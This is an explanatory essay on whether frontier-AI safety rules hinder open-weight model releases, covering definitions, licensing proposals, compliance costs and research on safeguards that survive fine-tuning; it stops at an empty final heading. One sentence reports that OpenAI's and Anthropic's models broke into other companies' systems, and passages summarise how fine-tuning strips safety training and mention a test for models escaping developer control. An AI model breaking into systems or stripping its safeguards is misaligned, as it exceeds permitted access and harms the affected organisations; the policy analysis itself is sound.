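# Do safety rules for frontier AI act as barriers to open-weight model releases?

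## What is in dispute and what would count as a barrier

Safety rules for frontier AI are the laws, government programmes and company policies that require developers of the most capable AI models to test, document or safeguard a model before releasing it. Some proposals would also require developers to get permission before release. Critics say that such rules suit companies that keep their models on their own servers, and that they discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to download. Defenders answer that the rules apply to only a few large developers, and that a developer can publish a model and still comply.

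The dispute starts from a difference in control. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to plan a break-in to a hospital's computer network. If the developer runs the chatbot as a service, it can block that user, repair the safeguard that failed, or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model and the user runs a copy at home, it can do none of this. It can delete the file from its own page, but people can still keep and share existing copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call open release irreversible for this reason, and add that the developer does not normally see what people do with their copies. The difference is somewhat smaller in practice. Some people use published models through a hosting company, which knows what it is running and could help with monitoring, and a developer that runs its own service still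 has to notice misuse before it can stop it.

By late 2026, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had written a public letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Microsoft and Palantir co-signed it, Anthropic declined, and the White House expressed "strong support" for such models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that increasingly capable downloadable models could help people develop biological weapons. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models and Anthropic sells access to models it controls. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the critics' broader argument that rules penalising downloadable models would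 favour closed ones, and that a market with only a few closed providers invites regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

### Terms

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host, so the developer or host can monitor access and cut it off.

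Open-weight is a looser label than open-source. Under the definition used by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies software licences, an open-source release must also include information about the training data, and its licence may not rule out particular uses. Hardly any prominent model meets this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required data information. Amazon's Ergo, published in December 2026, is free to run, modify and redistribute, even commercially, but only within an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Such conditions do little to restore the developer's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models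 although the licence prohibited it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small amount of new data. It costs far less than the original training and can change how the model behaves, including by removing its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model for harmless purposes. A derivative is a copy or modified version of a model, including one fine-tuned by someone other than the developer. The limits of this category are unclear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a model's outputs, and even separate models trained on those outputs, as possible derivatives. A law that holds developers responsible for derivatives therefore needs to specify which ones it covers.

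A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need a measurable criterion, so they often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Chae and colleagues give the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Compute is a fairly good proxy for cost but only a rough one for danger. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 family, a set of open-weight models from 2023, would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

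### Who publishes weights

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open weights, though no longer all of them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and Ergo first among American ones. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above both. Other open-weight models include those Amazon (2026) chose to compare with Ergo: GLM 5.3 from Z.ai in China, Mistral Large 4 from France, and, from the United States, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

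The terms "open" and "closed" describe releases better than they describe companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, but Google also publishes the Gemma models, and OpenAI published GPT-2, closed GPT-3 and later published gpt-oss. Meta built its reputation in the field on the downloadable Llama models, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model and published the weights of a version of it in October 2026. Companies that do both have to decide case by case, and any effect of safety rules should show in those decisions.

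### Kinds of safety rule

Under licensing, nobody may develop or release a covered model without prior official permission. Open-weight advocates fear this form of regulation most. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a Wilson Center commentary, equates a licensing regime with "effectively closing all models" without explaining how one leads to the other. The claim is stronger than it needs to be, since a regulator could in principle license an open release. The worry makes more sense as a prediction that regulators may refuse, because an official who must approve an irreversible release has good reason to say no.

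Pre-release testing is the evaluation of a model for dangerous capabilities before it becomes available, whether by the developer, an auditor or a government. The tester need not have the power to block the release. In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the details the White House showed companies in August exempted open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the plan covered only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, that companies would submit them voluntarily, and that open-weight models might lose the exemption if their capabilities jumped.

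Safety-framework duties bind a developer to its own published rules on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what must be in place before release. Some laws require such a framework, though many companies adopted one without being legally required to. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows how a company applied its framework to an open release. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, evaluated it for the most severe risks, and reported that the model met the framework's thresholds. Companies differ widely, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one developer may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

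Liability and audit duties let a developer release what it likes, but it may have to pay for harm that follows or let an independent auditor check whether it kept its promises. These duties can become stricter or looser while the rules on release stay the same. In November 2026 a White House task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for twelve months, so that AI developers would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. A non-binding accord that leading AI companies had signed with the president endorsed independent auditors.

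Any of these duties can affect open and closed releases unequally, for instance when compliance requires being able to recall a model. Whether a particular duty does so is a factual question, and answering it requires a standard that does not assume the answer.

### A test for a de facto barrier

A de facto barrier is a rule that leaves open release legal but stops or spoils it in practice. A rule qualifies if three conditions hold:

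1. A developer withheld an open release, delayed it, weakened it, or kept it out of some region.
2. The rule caused this.
3. A comparable closed release did not suffer in the same way.

The condition about the release itself distinguishes predictions from events. Much of the evidence in this dispute consists of companies and investors predicting what a bill would do if it passed. They may be right, but their predictions don't show that a model was withheld. A bill that never became law can satisfy the condition only if some developer changed its plans in anticipation. Extra safety training like Meta's is a burden on the developer, but it counts as weakening a release only if it removes capabilities that users would otherwise have had.

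Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because developers have many other reasons to hold weights back. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, finds that the wait between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights has grown longer overall, while the reasons have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement. Its examples include Behemoth, a large Llama model whose weights Meta never published. The fact that weights were not published does not establish that regulation was the cause. Better evidence would be an explanation the developer gave at the time, or a model that it published everywhere except where the rule applied. Even the developer's explanation may be unreliable, since it is more comfortable to blame a regulator than a disappointing model or a change of business plan.

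Comparing an open release with a closed one excludes effects unrelated to openness. If a month of testing delays every new model by a month, the rule burdens all developers. It becomes a barrier to open release if the closed model is released after that month and the open one is not released at all. A rule can also burden closed models more than open ones. Under the American testing plan of August 2026, closed models faced a government review and open ones were exempt, so any delay the plan caused was not a barrier to open weights.

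A formal ban, by contrast, prohibits publication outright, so it is clear whom it affects without a causal inquiry. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The test will miss some start-ups that never plan an open release because of their lawyers' reading of the statute, since these companies leave no announcement or postponed date to find. A finding that no barrier has appeared therefore does not prove that none exists.

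### Marginal risk and justified refusals

A rule can meet all three conditions and still be a good rule, because calling it a barrier only describes its effect and leaves open whether that effect is worthwhile. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a safety law leads it to withhold the weights while a rival sells monitored access to an equally strong model. The law has been a barrier to open release, but it may also have done exactly what legislators wanted.

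That second judgement depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other available tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences already exist against it. The fourth step is to provide evidence that open models increase the risk. The last two are to estimate how easily society could defend against the added risk, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be correct, but they could not by themselves establish that open weights add risk.

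Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had fine-tuned open image models to make them, there were documented victims, and the models ran on ordinary laptops. The cybersecurity judgement was based on the models of early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for later ones. Xinhua notes that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

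How much an open model adds also depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with a web search but rather little compared with the same model behind a paid service whose filters people can get around. Frank uses this point to argue against restrictions. He says that closed models already give much of the same written help with weapons, that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does, and that the real obstacles are laboratory skill, materials and equipment. Amodei objects that a "sufficiently capable" system could use public materials to help spread disease, which amounts to denying that those obstacles will hold as models improve. The two disagree mainly about how much the next model will add, which studies of earlier models cannot settle.

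The baseline also shifts as models are released. Once one company has published a model with some dangerous capability, a second model of the same strength adds little risk, so a rule that blocks it seems to do only harm. Yet if each developer reasons this way about small steps beyond what is already public, the total risk can rise substantially even though no single release adds much. Similarly, the availability of foreign models is a reason not to hold back a model that merely matches what people can already download, but it doesn't justify releasing one that is well ahead.

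Marginal risk alone does not decide the matter either. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of withholding a model, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control, which some supporters of strict rules consider the main reason for those rules.

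## How safety duties can weigh more on open releases than on closed ones

A rule that applies equally to every frontier model can still burden open releases more than closed ones. This can happen when it requires developers to control a model after release, relies on safeguards that users can remove, holds developers responsible for versions other people make, imposes a fixed cost, or requires review before an irreversible step. A law may do several of these things or none, and better drafting can weaken most of the effects.

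### Duties that presuppose control after release

Once people are using a model, its developer may have to shut it down, monitor its use, recall a faulty version, or trace a harmful output to the person who requested it. A company that has published the weights can do these things only for the copies it hosts. Unless the law allows for this, the company can comply only by keeping the weights private. California's failed bill SB 1047 raised this worry because it would have required developers to have a full-shutdown capability in place before training began.

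Incident reporting rules can also assume that developers control their models after release. According to the National Law Review, an earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, listed unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failure of controls on modifying one as reportable incidents. Anyone may modify an open-weight model, so it is hard to say what a failure of those controls would be. Unauthorised use is also hard to define when a developer authorises almost everything. Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy for only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Even developers with such a policy often have no practical way to detect breaches.

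Where a safety duty weighs more on open releases, the best remedy is to change the duty. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that policy proposals too often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and governs its use. He wants duties to follow what each party knows and controls. His example, from outside AI, is a 2025 California law that required operating-system providers to collect users' ages at account setup. This made sense for iOS or Windows, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux and may have no central account system. Legislators then revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that allows copying, redistribution and modification.

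The equivalent for AI would be a duty to shut down the copies a developer hosts and to report the incidents it learns about. The RAISE Act went some way towards this by including no "kill switch" requirement, according to the National Law Review. Limiting the duty in this way removes the unequal burden, but it gives nobody control over downloaded copies. A legislator who considers shutdown essential for the most dangerous models will still object to publishing their weights.

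### Safeguards that users can remove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. The developer of a closed model can base that argument on training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. When a developer publishes the weights, only the protections inside the model go with them, and users can weaken those by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques with at most several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training.

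If a developer must show that safeguards will hold, the same model may pass as a closed release and fail as an open one. Suppose tests find that a model could help someone make a weapon if it did not refuse. With a closed release, the developer can still block the request and suspend the user, which isn't possible when people run an open model on their own computers.

Removing a model's safeguards adds little risk if the model could not help much with causing harm even without them. A developer can check this before release by fine-tuning its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The extra burden that safety duties place on open releases should therefore be greatest for the strongest models, and where it arises, it reflects a real difference in risk.

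### Research on safeguards that survive release

One technical approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that fine-tuning has nothing to recover. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of sensitive biology vocabulary. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Another version used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents during the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

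The researchers then asked the models biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On general tests, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly disabled one leading post-training safeguard but left the filtered models unchanged.

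These results are encouraging for open release, but they come from small models that were weaker than other open models of their size and had no training as chatbots. The multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A second safeguard helped with that, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much in absolute terms, and suggest that finding good enough training text may be the greater obstacle for an attacker. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce toxic language.

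Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because a developer that wants to sell full capabilities to vetted customers and publish a safer version would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. Much of what the model learns about virology ends up in that module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge.

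They tested the method on models with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A model's score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same performance, so 0.6 means 60% of the way through. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on subjects it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed subject it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. General language skill counts towards these scores, so 0.61 does not mean that the model kept 61% of its specialist knowledge. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss of removed subjects grew with size, which is the trend a frontier developer would want.

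The modular method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect. When only half of the training text was labelled by subject, the modular method scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Filtering did worse because it has to treat unlabelled text as harmless.

Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before an open release. Their evidence for that use is weaker than their evidence for controlling access to a closed model. They tested resistance to fine-tuning with about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data or compute to recover part of what was removed. They have not tested the method at frontier scale or after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The method also cannot neatly separate overlapping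 abilities. This may be a serious problem in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

If these methods work on frontier models, some developers could publish models they would otherwise withhold, but the open versions would lack abilities that the closed versions keep. A vaccine researcher who needs to run a model on her own computers, for instance, might lose the virology abilities she wanted. A rule that led to this result would make the open release less capable without preventing it.

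### Responsibility for derivatives

A developer may also have to answer for what others make from its weights. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, gives an example of why this worries open developers. Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, answered questions about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang in line with the Chinese government's position. Other people used about 0.03% of the original training time to fine-tune it into a model called Dolphin, which gave very different answers. If Dolphin had done something harmful, a rule on derivatives might have held Qwen's developer responsible for behaviour it neither chose nor knew about.

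This risk is hard to estimate because nobody can predict how many derivatives a model will have. A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its model can keep the modified copies on its own machines and withdraw them. An open developer can write restrictions into its licence, but Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models they examined used permissive licences, which place few restrictions on use.

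Legislators can limit the burden by deciding when responsibility passes to the person who modifies the model. They could set a compute threshold, such as the 25% of original training compute proposed for SB 1047. Howard points out that Dolphin fell far below that figure, so the original developer would have remained responsible. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, which would cost more than $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Few people who fine-tune a model spend close to that much, and small changes can matter a great deal.

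The other option is to exclude derivatives from the rules. The National Law Review describes the RAISE Act as imposing no liability for post-training. Under the act's amended text, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

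This largely answers the objection under the statute, but developers could still face ordinary negligence claims. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that no precedent establishes whether a company is negligent if its open frontier model later enables a large attack. There is also a case for keeping some responsibility with the original developer. It knows before release that people will modify the model cheaply, and it may be the only party able to test for the consequences or pay for the damage.

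### The fixed cost of compliance

Testing, documentation, audits and legal advice cost much the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A closed developer can recover the expense from its paying users. An open developer earns nothing directly from people who run the model themselves, so it has to cover the expense through hosting, support or some other business. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. Critics who accuse large laboratories of regulatory capture rely heavily on this difference.

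The burden of compliance can also recur. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter calls for a comprehensive risk-management process before each major deployment decision, including significant updates, and goes far beyond current industry practice.

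Published estimates of these costs are scarce and rough. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which AEI equates to about one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, compliance would cost between $214,000 and $562,000 that year.

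Language models are an odd source for such a figure. AEI defends using them because their estimates for three earlier AI bills were often close to the official ones, though higher for continuing costs. However, the official figures that AEI used included estimates for California privacy rules that could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, and an ordinary business's paperwork is a poor guide to the work of testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge. A count of hours also omits computing costs and outside auditors' fees.

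*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. One, from 2021, is that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. The other, from 2024, is that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates predate the Code of Practice and neither is about frontier models, so they do not show the cost of complying with the Code or with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

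A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on developers with smaller training budgets. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a rule costs $2 million per model. Without an exemption, this adds 4% to the cost of a $50 million training run but only 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion run. Now suppose that the rule applies only above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that training at that level costs about $100 million, based on 2024 figures.

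| Cost of training run | Added cost with no threshold | Added cost with a threshold at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 0% |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The threshold exempts the smaller developer and halves the highest burden in the table. Among the developers it covers, the smallest still pays ten times as large a share as the largest, and a developer just below the threshold saves $2 million by staying there. The result also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, a training run would cost about $10 million if cost rose in proportion to compute, so the rule would cover the $50 million run and the 4% burden would return. A fixed threshold of 10^26 will also reach smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper.

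The burden described so far depends on a developer's size, and a small closed developer would bear it too. Openness matters because it can reduce revenue. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on training and $2 million on compliance. If the closed one earns $200 million from its model and the open one earns $20 million from hosting and support, compliance costs the closed developer 1% of its revenue and the open developer 10%. A threshold based on training compute does not close that gap. The gap matters less for Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights but earn most of their money elsewhere. The most exposed developers are those that can afford a frontier training run but have no other large business to support it.

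Anthropic proposes requiring testing according to a model's capabilities and exempting smaller developers, according to Mishcon de Reya, which considers this the right structure but does not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone. Possible penalties also affect decisions about open releases. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, predicted that New York's RAISE Act would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development, but the bill then carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act, which New York will enforce from January 2027, is less harsh. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

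### Approval, delay and the cautious reviewer

Whether a developer can reverse a release matters a lot when someone else has to approve it. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a model has a probability *p* of turning out to be seriously harmful. Releasing it brings a benefit *B* if it is harmless and does damage *H* if it is harmful. Approval is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*.

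For example, if the possible damage is nine times the benefit, the reviewer should approve an open release only if *p* is below 10%. If the model is closed and its developer can withdraw it after a tenth of the damage has occurred, the limit rises to about 53%. Many models would therefore be approved as closed services but not as downloads, even though the reviewer has no prejudice against openness. The gap narrows if open release brings larger benefits. If it were worth three times as much as closed release, the limit for open models would rise from 10% to 25%.

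A real official has a further reason for caution: people will blame her for an attack by a model she approved, but they are unlikely to notice the research that a refused model would have made possible. Özcan and colleagues would open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. That standard is reasonable for an irreversible step, but it also means that uncertainty counts against release, and much about a new model is usually uncertain.

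Delay can hurt developers even if approval eventually comes. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months. A model that attracts users because it is the best one they can download might lose that position during a long review. Closed developers also lose sales while they wait, so delay weighs more on open models only if they wait longer or lose more of their value.

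Defenders' simplest reply is that rules can require testing and disclosure without requiring approval. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the amended RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the time of deployment. This does not in itself create a wait for approval. Where a review exists, the developer could first offer the model as a service and publish its weights later. This would give the reviewer some evidence while mistakes are still reversible, although it would reveal little about what people might do after fine-tuning.

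In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, a sponsor of the act also defends the time spent on testing. The sponsor argues that if one company tests for six months and its rival for three, the rival gains customers and the more careful company will shorten its testing next time. A common minimum for testing would prevent this. That is a good argument for making every company test, but it does not address the concern that an official will approve the closed model and refuse the open one.

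### Regulating deployment instead of release

Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, would regulate only deployment to avoid most of these problems. He defines release as making a model's weights and code available to others, such as by posting the weights on a website. Deployment means creating and running a system that uses them, such as a chatbot, whether for customers or inside the company.

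Howard argues that weights are lists of numbers and cannot harm anyone until somebody puts them into a working system. Regulators can test such a system under realistic conditions and require human oversight, appeals and monitoring. Many harmful uses, such as theft or illegal discrimination, are already crimes. Howard adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mainly deploy their strongest models and seldom release them, so a law aimed at release barely affects these companies but restricts their open competitors. He would instead have the law cover any system whose models together exceed a compute threshold, including merged and fine-tuned versions.

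Rules on deployment would work well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can identify and inspect. They would do much less about someone who downloads a model to commit a crime and has no intention of complying. Özcan and colleagues describe open weights as having "no undo button", which makes release the last point at which the developer can prevent such use. Howard himself says that nobody can restrict a released model to a particular group or stop people from fine-tuning it, which supports this part of the objection. Punishment after the fact may be enough for fraud, but it would be a poor response to an epidemic.

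The disagreement is therefore about which harms a law is meant to prevent. If most of them come from companies that deploy AI carelessly, Howard's proposal rightly places the duty on those companies. If the main fear is a single catastrophic act by someone the authorities cannot find in time, a law limited to deployment would apply too late to prevent it. Slater's principle that duties should follow control suggests a compromise. Open and closed developers have equal control over their models before release, so a law can require both to test and document them. Duties to monitor or withdraw a model would then apply only to whoever runs it.

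### An economic model of openness rules

Some laws exempt open models from part of their requirements. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when such an exemption would persuade a company to open its model. They describe a game between a generalist, which owns a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes it for a particular use. A regulator first sets an openness threshold, θ. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pays a penalty, *p*, if the model falls below θ. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. The specialist then decides how much to improve the model, and the two share the revenue.

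Opening the model has advantages and disadvantages for the generalist. It gives up revenue from selling access and spends more on documenting and releasing the model. In return it gains reputation, and users take over some of the cost of running the model. The specialist can also improve an open model more cheaply. Qiu and colleagues show that the generalist will close its model completely when

*p* < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − *c*) × α₁

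Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, ε is the gain in reputation, and *c* is the operating cost. The right-hand side is the amount the generalist loses by opening the model just enough to meet the threshold. For example, if performance is 1 before and after fine-tuning, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, the generalist loses 0.67 by meeting a threshold of 0.5. It therefore keeps the model closed if the penalty is lower than 0.67.

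A penalty too low to make the model more open just leaves the companies worse off. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. Between these extremes, the effect depends on the model's initial performance. When initial performance is low, regulation can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves the open model enough to increase the revenue they share. When it is high, the generalist could have earned a lot by keeping the model closed, and opening it mostly transfers money to the specialist.

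The game penalizes closed models, so it examines exemptions for openness and does not directly test whether safety duties discourage it. The result still helps with causation, because a company may turn down an exemption when selling access is more profitable, and in that case safety rules are not what keeps its weights private. The cost of releasing an open model also rises with its openness and performance, and Qiu and colleagues take this cost to include managing the model's safety risks. A safety rule that raised this cost would make the generalist more likely to close its model, as critics expect, but the game does not estimate how large the effect would be in practice.

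Qiu and colleagues simplify considerably. They reduce openness to one number, assume particular forms for costs and revenue, and leave out both competition between rival developers and harm to the public from misuse. When they find that a policy makes both players better off, they mean the two companies. A safety rule that costs those companies money could still be worthwhile for everyone else.

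## Licensing proposals in the United States, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, American politicians and researchers seriously debated licensing, the strictest kind of safety rule. Congress never adopted it, but people still use arguments from that debate for and against much lighter rules.

### The requests of 2023

The best-known request for licensing came from OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he called for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's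 control, and independent auditors would check the results.

Altman wanted to require licences only from developers whose models exceeded a threshold. He said that a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to set, though lawmakers would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects to be able to work below the threshold, and he said that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He added that open-source developers would still have to follow some rules because a smaller model can also do great harm.

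Altman's proposed threshold would have protected small open models, but an open developer that crossed it would have needed the same licence as OpenAI. He wanted licences to cover release as well as development, so publishing weights would presumably have required one. He did not explain how an agency could usefully revoke a licence once people had downloaded the weights. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, followed by monitoring from an agency with authority to recall models, though that authority would also be of little use against downloaded copies.

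OpenAI had little to lose from such a rule. Altman said in written testimony that the company shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, in part to protect its intellectual property. This gave critics grounds for suspicion, although his proposed threshold would not have covered most of OpenAI's open competitors at the time. His emphasis had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025, when he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

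Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a fuller case for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in July 2023. They gave three reasons why the most capable models need special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly once someone publishes, copies or steals them. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. A developer would have to assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

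The paper treats open release as a way for dangerous models to spread, so a licensing system based on its proposals would have to cover the publication of weights. But Anderljung and colleagues did not draft a law, and they said they were unsure about many design details. The paper's other proposals do not depend on a licence, since a government can require developers to report on their models and follow standards without approving each release.

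Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a legislative framework for AI licensing on 8 September 2023. The one-page framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body would have had the power to audit applicants.

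The framework contains no compute threshold and does not mention open source or weights. A small company with an open facial-recognition model might therefore have needed a licence, which goes well beyond what Altman had asked for. The framework also called for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, which could have affected open models even more. It does not specify whether publishing weights counts as a transfer. If publication did count, a developer could not have complied while releasing such models openly, because anyone in those countries can download published weights.

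Supporters of licensing saw control over the spread of models as an advantage. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, endorsed licences for models like GPT-4 and measures against unintended proliferation. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. By the spring of 2024, four other senators had a narrower plan. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on testing frontier models without the licence they had proposed earlier.

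### Would licensing work, and whom would it favour?

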